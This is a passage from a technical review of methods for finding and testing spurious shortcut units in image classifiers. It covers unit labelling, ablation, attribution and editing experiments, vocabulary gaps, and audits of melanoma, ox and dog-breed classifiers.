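The ResNet in the ox audit also has a unit that responds to people with dark skin and matters for the class "steel drum". Dreyer and colleagues are concerned that the network uses this unit for a musical instrument, which could indicate a fairness problem. They don't object to the unit itself, since a network may reasonably represent different groups of people with different units. The flag therefore applies to the unit's use for "steel drum", and deleting the unit altogether could make the network worse at recognising people with dark skin.

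This case also shows why a stable correlation can still deserve a flag. Steel drums come from the Caribbean, and many of their players are Black, so the correlation may well hold in new photographs. Bell and Wang make a similar point about pictures of nurses and chief executives. Most nurses are women, and most chief executives of large companies are men, but a model that relies on these facts can still reinforce stereotypes. For "steel drum", an auditor should test whether the network recognises the instrument equally well with different players, and whether it detects a drum when a dark-skinned person is holding something else.

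### Expert judgement or behavioural criteria

The main argument for expert judgement is that it can take the classifier's purpose into account. An expert can object to dark skin as evidence for a drum even if the network makes no errors on the available images, and can reject a concept that appears in every picture of the class. Enouen and Galhotra add that an expert may want to keep a spurious-looking concept because it works well in practice. The weaknesses are that the students disagreed with each other and that the lists treat snow and grass inconsistently. Experts can also list only the concepts that come to mind.

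Behavioural criteria are easier to repeat, and they direct attention to concepts that change the model's prediction. This focus helps considerably when nearly every class depends on some context, as the audit of 26 classes suggests, because flagging all such context would produce a list too long to act on.

However, choosing the test images is also a judgement. Bell and Wang note that no model can perform well on every possible set of images, and that researchers seldom specify which sets matter. A correlation may pass a test on photographs from another city but fail one on photographs from another continent. It therefore seems best to let people who know the task decide which concepts belong to a class, and to use behavioural tests to decide which of the remaining units to deal with first. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and users both help define such tests, since developers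 may not foresee the conditions in which users will need the classifier to work.

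## Whether a flagged unit drives the classifier's decision

Even if a unit's label is accurate and the concept is spurious, the classifier might give the same answers without the unit. If an auditor has flagged a "scale bar" unit in a melanoma classifier, for example, two causal claims need different kinds of test.

To test whether scale bars activate the unit, the auditor adds a bar to the image or erases one and records the unit's activation. To test whether the unit changes the output, the auditor leaves the image alone, sets the unit to a different value, and records any change in the score for "melanoma".

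Whether a unit's label is accurate and whether the unit affects the classifier's decision are separate questions. A unit may respond reliably to scale bars but have little effect on later layers, and a unit that pushes the output strongly towards melanoma may respond to hairs rather than to the concept in its label. Even a unit that is active almost only for one class may have little effect on the decision. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that silencing a neuron usually has little effect on accuracy, and that the size of the effect is not strongly related to how selectively the neuron responds to a class.

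### Where attribution scores fit in

Intervening on every unit for every class would take a long time in a large network, so an auditor may first rank the units by an attribution score. Dreyer and colleagues used relevance scores from Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) in their ox and melanoma audits. A unit's relevance score is its share of the class output on one image. CRP calculates these scores by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. The auditor can also start the backward pass from a single unit to see which units in the layer below supplied its activation. In the ox audit, this showed that the "long fur" unit depended on grass.

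The idea is easiest to see in the last layer before the output, where the score for class $c$ is often a weighted sum of activations:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

If unit $k$ has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the score, and setting the activation to zero removes 1.5. CRP's rules for dividing the output are more elaborate, but the principle is similar. In earlier layers, the unit's contribution and the effect of removing it can differ, because a small change may not affect later units, while a large one may change their outputs sharply.

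Attribution is stronger evidence than a correlation between the unit and the class, because it accounts for the weights that connect them. It describes how the network arrived at its output but doesn't show what the output would have been without the unit, so it is weaker evidence than an intervention.

The scores can still help an auditor predict the effect of ablating a unit. In the ox audit, single units in the ResNet-50 had up to 60.8% of the relevance, compared with at most 8.0% in the VGG-16, so ablating one unit is more likely to have a visible effect in the ResNet. However, these figures are the highest values on any test image, so a unit's high score may come from one unusual picture.

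### Editing the concept in or out of an image

Zaigrajew and colleagues checked some of LINE's labels by altering photographs of scenes with an image-editing model. Removing a volcano lowered the "volcano" unit's activation to near zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" unit. Altering or removing a barometer reduced a third unit's activation. These results support those units' labels, but they don't show how often LINE's labels are right, because the test used units already strongly associated with their labels.

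The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the image. The edited image also sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which alone could lower the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed this problem when editing larger numbers of images and recommend inspecting the results by hand.

A control edit would help separate the two explanations. The auditor could have the same model remove an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph, and save both edited images at the same resolution. If the unit's activation falls as much after the control edit as after the original edit, the original fall is weak evidence for the label.

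Both erasing and adding a concept are worth doing, because erasing it from a picture shows whether the unit's activation depended on it there, and adding it to other pictures shows whether it is enough to activate the unit.

*DiG-IN* works the other way round, from the unit's activation to the picture. Starting from a real photograph $x$, it uses an image generator to search for a new image $x'$ that maximises

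$$\pm a_k(x') - w\, \lVert S \odot (x' - x) \rVert^2$$

The plus sign raises the unit's activation and the minus sign lowers it. The mask $S$ is 1 on the class object and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes to the object but not to the background. (The full method adds a similar penalty on the generator's internal version of the image.)

Besides the "fiddler crab" unit, which turned out to respond to sand, the paper tested a unit that earlier researchers had marked as spurious for "prairie chicken". Raising its activation added dry grass to the image, and lowering it removed the grass. Because the auditor doesn't have to name the concept in advance, this method can confirm a label or show that it is wrong.

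The penalty that protects the object biases the result, because it pushes changes into the background for every unit. The paper reports this bias in a small check of four spurious units and four units that respond to the class object. The check measured the share of each unit's activation that came from outside the object in the generated images. The share was higher for the spurious units, as expected, but the penalty tends to raise it for the others too. An auditor could rerun the search without the penalty and see whether the background still changes.

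### From the edited image to the class score

In the *DiG-IN* images, the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" and "prairie chicken" also changed greatly with the unit's activation, although the animal hardly changed. This is good evidence that the backgrounds influence the decision, but weaker evidence that the chosen unit does, because adding sand to a picture affects every unit that responds to sand.

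The earlier method used for comparison in *DiG-IN* drove the same units to higher activations by adding mostly artificial patterns to the images, but this usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class. An image can activate a spurious unit very strongly and still look so unnatural that an auditor can learn little about ordinary photographs from the classifier's answer.

The generated pictures in the ox audit have a similar limitation, since nobody changed a unit. The AUCs are also hard to interpret for single concepts, because they compare the generated pictures with real photographs of oxen. An AUC above 0.98 means a picture of palm trees hardly ever got a higher "ox" score than a picture of an ox. That would be true even if palm trees raised the score considerably. To measure what palm trees contribute, an auditor should compare the same scene with and without them.

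An auditor can connect the concept, the unit and the output by combining an edit with an intervention. Let $x$ be a photograph without the concept and $x'$ the same photograph with it. The auditor first measures how much the concept raises the class score, $s(x') - s(x)$. The next step is to run $x'$ again while holding unit $k$ at the activation it had on $x$, which gives the score $s_k(x')$. For a convolutional unit, this means holding the whole activation map. The share of the effect that depends on the unit is

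$$\frac{s(x') - s_k(x')}{s(x') - s(x)}$$

Suppose adding a scale bar to an image raises the melanoma score from 1.0 to 3.0, but only to 1.8 when we hold the "scale bar" unit at its value from before the bar was added. The unit then accounts for (3.0 − 1.8)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 60% of the effect. If the score still reaches 3.0, either the bar influences the classifier through a route that doesn't involve this unit, or another unit can fully compensate for it.

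### MILAN's removal of text units

The class-name experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* involved intervening on the units themselves. Half of the training images had the correct class name in the corner, but each of the 1,000 test images had a randomly chosen name that was usually wrong. The misleading text reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 11 points, from 69.9% without it to 58.8% on these adversarial images.

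Hernandez and colleagues removed the 300 units with text-related labels one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on validation images, which resembled the training images. They then removed the units in sequence without restoring any, starting with those whose individual removal had reduced accuracy the least.

After 13 ablations, accuracy on the adversarial images had risen by 4.9 percentage points. When all units were ranked in the same way regardless of their labels, the gain was less than one point, so the labels probably added useful information beyond the ranking.

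The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because Hernandez and colleagues used the adversarial test images to decide where to stop. An auditor who doesn't yet know the shortcut would have no such images. The researchers therefore also tried a rule that uses only validation accuracy and stops at the last point before that accuracy declines permanently. This rule selected eight units and gave a gain of 3.1 points.

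The order of removal may also be one reason why more than half of the 11-point loss remained. Half of the validation images had the correct name on them, so a unit that helps the network read names would be useful there and come late in the ranking. The procedure therefore tends to spare the text units that the network relies on most, which protects ordinary accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that the 13 units together affected decisions through the text, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

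### MAIA's selection of units in a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues used the Spawrious dataset to test MAIA on a dog-breed classifier. In this dataset of generated images, each breed's usual background changes between training and testing.

The last layer before the output had 512 units. The researchers first narrowed these to the 50 most informative, using a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. MAIA examined those 50 and kept 22. The researchers then trained a new output layer on the 22 units, using images that still had the misleading backgrounds.

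| Units used | Images used to choose units or set weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512, original network | Misleading backgrounds | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by regression | Misleading backgrounds | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | Misleading backgrounds | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by regression | Misleading backgrounds | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | Misleading backgrounds | 83.7% |
| 147 chosen by regression | Balanced backgrounds | 83.0% |
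| 22 chosen by regression | Balanced backgrounds | 86.5% |

The most useful control is the random selection, which also used 22 units and a new output layer but was 13 points less accurate than MAIA's selection. The improvement must therefore come mainly from which units MAIA kept, not from having fewer of them.

This still isn't an ablation of spurious units in the original network, because the new output layer gave the remaining units new weights and the final classifier may use them differently. MAIA also rejected any unit that responded to several breeds, even if the unit had nothing to do with the background, so some of the 28 rejected units may have responded to a feature such as short legs, which corgis and dachshunds share.

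In the last two rows, a balanced set of only 320 images was enough to match or beat MAIA's selection. But building such a set requires knowing that the background is the problem, whereas MAIA received no information about the shortcut.

### Pruning and retraining the melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues tried two ways to repair the skin-cancer classifier after finding units for red skin, plasters and rulers. One was to prune the 40 units linked to spurious concepts, out of 512 in the last layer before the output, without further training. The other was to retrain the network on different data. They used the images that most activated the flagged units to find and remove training images with these artefacts. During retraining, they also pasted artefacts onto random images so that the artefacts would no longer predict the diagnosis.

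Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. An auditor who looked only at these results might have concluded that pruning was sufficient.

Dreyer and colleagues then added artefacts to the clean test images, pasting in rulers and plasters cut from real photographs and using a reddish hue to imitate red skin. The pruned classifier was only slightly less sensitive to these changes than the original. Adding red colour to non-melanoma images still reduced its accuracy by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity.

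The flagged units may well have contributed to the effect, but the network evidently had other ways to respond to the artefacts. The labels were still useful because they helped identify the training images that needed to be removed.

Red colour shifted the classifier's decisions in a surprising direction. In the CRP analysis, the red-skin unit strongly supported the diagnosis "other", so more red should have made "other" more likely. But the classifier has only two answers, so the errors on non-melanoma images were false diagnoses of melanoma. This may be because a hue over the whole image also changes the colour of the lesion, which other units use. The red-skin unit's relevance on ordinary images did not predict the effect of reddening an image.

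### When another unit takes over

Ablation can give a misleading result even if the auditor has found a unit that carries the shortcut. Suppose a classifier answers "melanoma" whenever a score is above 2, and the lesion itself contributes 1 to it. Units A and B each have an activation of 1 if the picture contains a scale bar and 0 if it doesn't.

In one version of the network, a later layer uses only the larger of the two activations, so the score is $1 + 4\max(A, B)$. In another version, the layer adds them, so the score is $1 + 2A + 2B$. The table shows the results for a picture with a scale bar.

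| Change | Score, larger activation | Score, sum | Answer in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | Melanoma |
| A set to 0 | 5 | 3 | Melanoma |
| B set to 0 | 5 | 3 | Melanoma |
| A and B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | Other |
| Scale bar erased | 1 | 1 | Other |

The scale bar determines the answer in both versions of the classifier, but ablating either unit alone never changes that answer. In the version that adds the two activations, ablating one unit does change the score, so the auditor can detect the effect by recording the score as well as the answer. In the version that uses only the larger activation, either unit can fully replace the other, so the auditor has to ablate both to see an effect.

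Real networks also contain parts that can make up for the loss of others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed units singly and in pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and found that several units carried some of the same features. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ablated whole blocks of layers in a modern vision model and found compensation. It compared these ablations with changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed, and found that the compensation depended on the block's content, not only on the size of the disturbance. An auditor could use a similar control for single units.

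Researchers have studied this kind of compensation, often called self-repair, more closely in language models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that it can make a component look less important than it is. The paper argues that some components counteract others all the time and have less to counteract when one of the others is removed, so the compensation is not a response to the damage. If vision networks contain similar components, ablating a flagged unit would remove its push towards the class and also weaken the opposing push.

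To look for backups, an auditor could start with units whose top-activating images resemble those of the flagged unit. Dreyer and colleagues measure redundancy by comparing each unit's SemanticLens vector with that of the most similar other unit. They found more redundancy in larger networks, such as the ResNet-101, and in a VGG-13 when it was trained with drop-out, which sets random activations to zero during training and so trains the network to cope with missing units. However, units with similar vectors don't necessarily do the same job. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a fish, which an image–text model represents similarly but a classifier that has to distinguish the two animals may treat very differently.

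### Units with a legitimate second role

A unit can respond to both a shortcut and valid evidence. Suppose unit B in the version that adds activations also responds to irregular dark streaks, which are a genuine sign of melanoma. On a melanoma with streaks and no scale bar, the score is 1 + 2 = 3 and the classifier is correct. Ablating B lowers the score to 1, and the classifier misses the cancer. If the auditor looks only at overall accuracy, the loss of valid evidence could hide the benefit of removing the shortcut.

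Hernandez and colleagues found a unit that MILAN's label linked to both animals and vehicles. The unit strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". Removing the unit might prevent this error, but it would probably also remove good evidence for jeeps.

Such units can look unimportant in an ordinary ablation test. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues ablated units of an ImageNet classifier in different orders, 2% at a time. Accuracy fell less when they started with the units whose labels contained the most dissimilar words than when they ablated units at random. These units matter little for average accuracy, but at least one of them can cause a serious error on certain images.

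An auditor should therefore report the effect of an ablation separately for images with the spurious concept, images with the unit's other concept, and images with neither. For a shortcut, the effect also depends on whether the concept points to the right class. Removing a unit that detects text should reduce accuracy when the name written in the image is correct and increase it when the name is wrong, so the two effects can cancel out in a mixed test set.

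### Why zero can be the wrong value

Setting a unit to zero can remove more than the flagged concept's effect, because the unit may have a nonzero activation even when the concept is absent. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on skin images without a scale bar and 6 on those with one, and its weight for melanoma is 2. Setting it to zero on an image with a bar lowers the melanoma score by 12. The bar accounts for only 2 of those points, and the other 10 come from moving the unit to a value it never has on skin images.

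How serious the problem is depends on the network. Many convolutional networks turn negative values into zeros, so zero is often a normal activation at a given position in the image, although the average over a whole map may rarely be zero. Many units in vision transformers can take both negative and positive values, and zero may be in the middle of their usual range.

Two common alternatives are to use the unit's average activation over a dataset and its activation on another image. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats all three choices as doses of the same intervention, whose sizes depend on the data. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about a unit's importance just because they used different replacement values.

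The most informative replacement value for a flagged unit is usually its activation on the same photograph without the spurious concept. In the example, this replacement changes the unit's activation from 6 to 5 and the score by 2, which is the scale bar's contribution through this unit. Obtaining this value requires a good edit of the photograph. If that isn't possible, the unit's average activation over similar images without the concept is a reasonable substitute.

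### The minimum evidence for a causal claim

To claim that a flagged unit drives a decision, an auditor needs at least three results for the same unit, on images like those the classifier will process.

1. Adding the spurious concept to an image raises the unit's activation, and removing the concept lowers it. Control edits of a similar size have much less effect.
2. When the concept is present, returning the unit to its activation without the concept removes a substantial part of the concept's effect on the class score. Equally large changes to other units in the layer do not.
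3. The change in the score is large enough to alter the classifier's answer on a stated share of the images. If only the score moves, it is safer to say that the unit contributes to the decision.

None of the experiments described here provides all three for a single unit. LINE measures only how its edits affect activations, and *DiG-IN* changes the whole background along with the unit. MILAN's experiment removed 13 units at once, the melanoma repair removed 40, and the dog classifier received a new output layer.

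If adding a scale bar makes the classifier label harmless moles as melanomas, but returning the flagged unit to its activation without the scale bar has little effect, the auditor should keep the flag for now. The auditor should then repeat the intervention on the unit together with its likely backups. If adding the scale bar still changes the label, the classifier has a shortcut that the flagged units don't account for.

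## Shortcuts that the vocabulary has no word for

A shortcut may go unflagged because the unit responsible for it has the wrong label or no label. When the vocabulary lacks the right word, how the method treats bad matches determines whether the unit gets a wrong label or none.

### What happens when the right word is missing

Suppose a unit responds to watermarks, and the auditor's vocabulary contains only names of objects, animals and scenes. The program compares the unit's top-activating images with every entry. The best match is "poster", with a similarity of 0.24, which is below the 0.25 for an empty prompt, the baseline that SemanticLens subtracts. The table shows the unit's label with this vocabulary and with two longer ones (all figures are invented).

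| Vocabulary | Best match | Similarity | Minus empty prompt | Label if the program must choose | Label with a threshold of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, animals, scenes | "poster" | 0.24 | −0.01 | "poster" | none |
| The same plus "graphics" | "graphics" | 0.26 | 0.01 | "graphics" | none |
| The same plus "graphics" and "watermark" | "watermark" | 0.30 | 0.05 | "watermark" | "watermark" |

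Forcing a choice of label hides the shortcut. If the unit matters for the class "carton", an auditor who searches the labels for "watermark" finds nothing, and one who reads "poster" or "graphics" may assume the unit responds to printed cardboard. With the threshold, the unit has no label, but the auditor can see that something unexplained supports "carton" and can look at the unit's images.

In CLIP-Dissect, a missing word can even make a wrong one look more certain, because each image's probabilities add up to 1 over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, whose similarities to an image are 0.30 for "watermark", 0.24 for "poster" and 0.20 for "dog", and the scaling factor $a$ is 100. "Poster" then has a probability of 0.2%. If the auditor deletes "watermark", the probability of "poster" rises to 98%. With thousands of other words in the vocabulary, the rise would usually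 be smaller. A high probability therefore shows only that a word fits better than the other entries.

### How much the list matters

*Network Dissection* noted in 2017 that a unit that detects a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if people would easily understand the concept. Broden covers 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 47 textures and 11 colours. According to the paper, raters accepted so few of the labels for AlexNet's first layer because Broden lacks enough simple visual terms.

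Comparing CLIP-Dissect's labels with ImageNet's class names shows how much the vocabulary matters. Oikarinen and Weng tried five vocabularies on the same network and probe images, so the differences must come from the vocabulary.

| Vocabulary | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
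| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

Adding 17,000 common words to the shortest English list raised the score by 0.11. Switching from the longest list to the 1,000 correct names raised it by another 0.45. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, since many ImageNet classes are dog breeds and other narrow categories, and the label "dog" for a komondor unit would rarely mislead an auditor. But nobody can list the correct names for hidden units in advance.

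In the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues began with a list of concepts that included cattle breeds, farm work such as ploughing, and physical attributes such as horns. No concept on the list matched the units for three shortcuts (palm trees, watermarks and Indian people) better than the empty prompt did, so the researchers had to identify those units from their images.

English has words for these things, but the list lacked them because people describing an ox don't think of palm trees. Adding more cattle terms would not have helped. Once the researchers had seen the images, they could add the missing concepts to the list of spurious ones and score every unit against them. If the program had been required to label every unit, it would have given each of these three the nearest term from the original list, and the researchers would have had no obvious reason to look at the images.

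One word missing from the vocabulary can also hide several shortcuts. The watermark unit was also highly relevant for "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe", and the unit for Indian people was also highly relevant for "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

### Do free-text labels solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to let a program write its own labels, and Zaigrajew and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach. LINE's language model, which adds concepts to ImageNet's class names, supplied the selected label for 25% of units on average, and for up to 44% depending on the network. Many units evidently respond more strongly to concepts outside the class names.

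The 25% is only a rough measure of how often a word is missing from the vocabulary. A new concept counts even if the best class name was already a good label, as long as the pictures generated for the concept activate the unit slightly more than those for the class name. LINE also puts only ten class names on its scoreboard, so in some cases the language model's concept may have scored higher than those ten but not higher than all of the other 990.

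Free text also has gaps. MILAN can combine words freely, but it learned to describe units from human annotations, and Oikarinen and Weng point out that this limits its use on tasks outside that dataset. In their test on ImageNet output units, its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.28 to the class names, while Network Dissection scored 0.30 with Broden's fixed list. The comparison puts MILAN at a slight disadvantage because its descriptions are often phrases, which can be accurate without resembling a class name, but it provides no evidence that free text alone makes labels more accurate.

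The concepts that LINE misses, such as the graduation clothing, depend on where its search begins. A longer search might not have helped. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds from 10 to 20 for two other networks, the scores hardly improved after round 15. CLIP-Dissect, by contrast, labelled a unit in a different network "graduating", a word from its list of 20,000. The advantage of a long fixed list is that the program scores every entry, whereas LINE tests only the concepts that the language model proposes.

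An auditor can check whether a fixed list contains "watermark" but can't list the phrases that a captioner or language model would never produce. MILAN and LINE also return text for every unit, so they don't mark the ones they fail to explain. LINE does store the score of every concept, so an auditor could set aside units whose best score is low.

### Vocabularies for a single field

Describing medical images requires terms that are rare in everyday English. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* describes a list of 763 concepts drawn up with two radiologists. Of these, 369 concern mammography and come from the standard reporting system for breast imaging, the findings recorded in a public dataset, radiology reports generated for that dataset, and the radiologists themselves. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, objects, colours and natural things.

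The method found plausible units in a network trained on mammograms. For one unit, four of the five best-matching concepts mentioned implants, and four of its five top-activating images showed one. For another, all five concepts contained the word "calcification", and all five images showed calcifications, which appear as bright spots.

The details of these labels were less reliable. The implant concepts included "peri-implant fluid", which can't be seen on a mammogram. The calcification concepts included "stable calcification", which can only be judged by comparing images from two dates. A radiologist confirmed only three of the five calcification types in the images. The paper suggests that a single keyword sometimes decides the match and the rest of the phrase has little effect. Splitting a field into finer terms may therefore produce labels that look more precise than they are, and an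 auditor should trust "calcification" more than the adjective in front of it.

A specialist list also needs a labelling model that can match its terms to images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* questions whether ordinary CLIP is suitable, because its training data probably included mammograms only by accident and did not include the accompanying reports. In one experiment, the researchers replaced both the network under study and the labelling model with versions that had no training on mammograms. The labels then included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". The paper takes this as a sign that the network had not learned the medical concepts, but the change of labelling model could also explain it.

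The main weakness of a vocabulary taken from radiology reports, for finding shortcuts, is that radiologists write those reports to describe the patient. The mammography terms fall into five groups: anatomy, locations, findings, interpretations and follow-up. Such terms will probably cover diseases better than the marks, labels and borders that equipment leaves on an image. The dermatology test by Bouanani and colleagues is an extreme case because it offered only eight diagnoses, so even a unit that responds to rulers would have been given the name of a disease. An auditor could ask the technicians who take the images to suggest more terms, since they know what else appears in the picture.

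### Inspecting the units that matter most

Another approach is to find suspicious units without any vocabulary and name them afterwards. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, let people judge the units that contribute most to each class. They measure the importance of unit $j$ for class $i$ as

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \cdot w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation on training images that the network classifies as $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects the unit to the class.

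Five paid workers looked at each of 1,160 pairs of a unit and a class, covering the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each pair, they saw the five images of the class that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and versions of these images altered to activate the unit more. The altered images help when the highlighting is ambiguous. In one case, the highlighting covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

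The workers then said whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and explained their answer in their own words. For 160 pairs, spread over 93 classes, most workers chose a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi deliberately included the classes on which classifiers did best and worst, so the result doesn't mean that 40% of all ImageNet classes have such a unit.

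The workers aren't limited to a concept list, so they can see that wires aren't part of a cougar even if they had never thought about wires before. But the feature has to be visible as a region of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that the procedure may miss signals such as a person's gender or race, which highlighting can't isolate.

Ranking units by their average contribution also favours concepts that appear in most images of a class. Suppose a bird-feeder unit adds 4 points to the "hummingbird" score in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.6. Five other units that each add 1 point in every image would fill the top five places and leave the feeder out. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top five units in the network from *Salient ImageNet* did not include one for the bird feeder.

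Their own method ranks combinations of units by how much their contribution varies between images of the class. In the example, the feeder's contribution has a variance of about 2 and the constant contributions have a variance of 0, so the feeder would rank first. The method takes the 128 combinations with the largest variance and generates an artificial image for each. A person then reviews the ten whose artificial images the network most confidently assigns to the class. A shortcut that appears in nearly every image of the class contributes almost the same amount each time, so this method could miss it. The ranking in *Salient ImageNet* has the opposite weakness, so it is worth using the two together.

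Neuhaus and colleagues also show that a network can be repaired without naming the spurious feature. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious combination's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. They tested it on Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, none containing the class object. They measured AUC, here the probability that a test image of the class gets a higher class probability than one of these photographs. For the network in which they had found the features, the average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For stronger networks, the AUC gain was much smaller, often less than 0.01.

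### Looking for units unlike the rest

People can review five or ten candidates per class, but not every unit in a large network. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) narrows the search by looking for units that behave unlike the others in their layer. The idea is that watermarks and similar artefacts have little in common with the objects a classifier is supposed to recognise.

To compare units $i$ and $j$, the method collects images that strongly activate each of them and records the average activation of both units on both sets. Let $r_{ij}$ hold the two averages on unit $i$'s images and $r_{ji}$ the two averages on unit $j$'s images. The distance between the units is

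$$d(i, j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

For example, suppose two dog units have average activations of 5 and 4 on the first unit's images, and 4 and 5 on the second's. The cosine is 40/41, so the distance is 0.11. If a dog unit and a watermark unit each have an average activation of 5 on their own images and 0 on the other's, the cosine is 0 and the distance is 0.71. A standard outlier-detection program then uses these distances to find units far from the rest. The images can be real or generated from the network itself.

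In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained one network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to find the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. The AUC averaged 0.90 across five outlier-detection programs, compared with 0.80 for a distance based on ordinary correlation, but individual programs ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 on the same distances. The test is also fairly easy, because white digits on black look nothing like photographs, whereas a watermark usually sits on top of an ordinary picture.

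The results on real networks are more relevant to an audit. In three widely used ImageNet classifiers, the method found outlying units that appear to detect watermarks, including Chinese and Latin text. An unexpectedly small distance between units can also reveal a shared shortcut. The output units for "broom" and "safe" in a ResNet-18 were close together, and the images that activated both had only a watermark in common. Dreyer and colleagues' watermark unit, in a different ImageNet classifier, also mattered for "safe", so the link between watermarks and "safe" is more likely to come from the training images.

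Bykov and colleagues concede that some outliers detect unusual concepts that are relevant to the task. Being an outlier is therefore a reason to look at a unit's images, but not enough to flag the unit. The method can also miss spurious concepts that resemble legitimate ones. In a classifier of animals and landscapes, for example, a grass unit would probably be close to many other units for outdoor scenes.

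### Using the classifier's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* finds candidate shortcuts by examining the model's errors. The method needs held-out images with class labels, but nobody has to label backgrounds or any other spurious concept.

1. For each class, it cuts patches from the images that the network assigns to the class and records a late layer's activations on them.
2. It breaks these activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, ten per class in the experiment on bird photographs. Each pattern is a direction in activation space and can involve many units.
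3. For every misclassified image, it calculates how the layer's activations $a$ should change to reduce the error $L$, and takes one step in that direction: $a' = a - d \, \nabla_a L$, where $d$ is the size of the step.
4. It records which patterns the step adds or removes.

The reasoning is that when the network fails to recognise a waterbird, the picture still shows the bill and feathers and is more likely to lack water. The step that corrects the error should therefore add the pattern for water. When the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the step should remove that pattern. A pattern's score is the average of two shares: how often the step adds it to missed members of the class, and how often the step removes it from images wrongly assigned to the class. Changes in the opposite direction count against each share. If the step adds the water pattern to 70% of missed waterbirds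 and removes it from 60% of false ones, the score is 0.65. The paper treats any score above 0.55 as suspicious.

On the bird photographs, the patches for patterns above this threshold were on average more than 80% background. Suppressing these patterns raised accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which the network did worst. Suppressing the same number of random patterns gave 43.7%, so the improvement evidently depended on using the score to choose the patterns.

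The method names the patterns only after ranking them, using an open-vocabulary classifier. For landbirds, the names included "bamboo" and "damselfly", and for waterbirds, "wave", "sea" and "blue whale". The pictures presumably contained no blue whales, but a wrong name does little harm at this stage, because the pattern has already been flagged as suspect and its patches can be inspected.

The order matters even more in an experiment on faces, where the network had to recognise blond hair and the training data linked blond hair with women. The suspicious patterns had labels such as "human hair" and "hair wig". An auditor who started from the labels would have approved them, since the network is supposed to look at hair. The patches suggested that one pattern captured the hair's shape and length, not its colour. Suppressing the suspicious patterns raised accuracy on the worst group from 43.4%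 to 53.8%. Suppressing random patterns gave 45.4%, but this result varied widely between runs, so the evidence is weaker than for the birds.

The method relies on the network's mistakes on held-out images. If those images share the training images' correlation, there may be too few mistakes to analyse, in which case the paper suggests collecting harder test images. The method may also raise false alarms. In a test with coloured digits, networks trained without a spurious correlation had no pattern above 0.7, but some could still have exceeded the threshold of 0.55.

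### Reporting how much remains unexplained

Audits that start from labels can at least state how much of a decision they leave unexplained. An auditor could do this with relevance scores of the kind that Dreyer and colleagues calculate. If $R_k(x)$ is unit $k$'s relevance for class $c$ on image $x$, $X_c$ is a set of test images of the class, and $N$ is the set of unlabelled units in a layer, the unexplained share is

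$$U_c = \frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x \in X_c} \frac{\sum_{k \in N} |R_k(x)|}{\sum_k |R_k(x)|}$$

The absolute values prevent units that support the class from cancelling out those that oppose it. In an invented example, an image of an ox has relevance scores of 3 for "hooves", 2 for "horns" and 1 for "cart", and two unlabelled units have scores of 2.5 and −0.5. The unlabelled units account for 3 of 9 points, or 33%. If the auditor looks at the images for the 2.5 unit, finds palm trees and labels it, the unlabelled share falls to 0.5 of 9, or 6%. Inspecting the unlabelled units with the largest absolute relevance first therefore reduces this share fastest.

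The unexplained share means little without the threshold for accepting a label. A program that must label every unit would have a share of 0%, even if it labelled the palm-tree unit "horns". A high share doesn't prove that a shortcut exists. In a VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found many units that matched neither valid nor spurious concepts, partly because some were polysemantic.

An average can also hide a rare shortcut. If an unlabelled watermark unit accounts for 60% of the decision on 2% of the images and for nothing on the rest, it adds only 1.2 percentage points to $U_c$. The auditor should also report the highest share on any single image and look at that image.

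## Shortcuts that the probe images do not show

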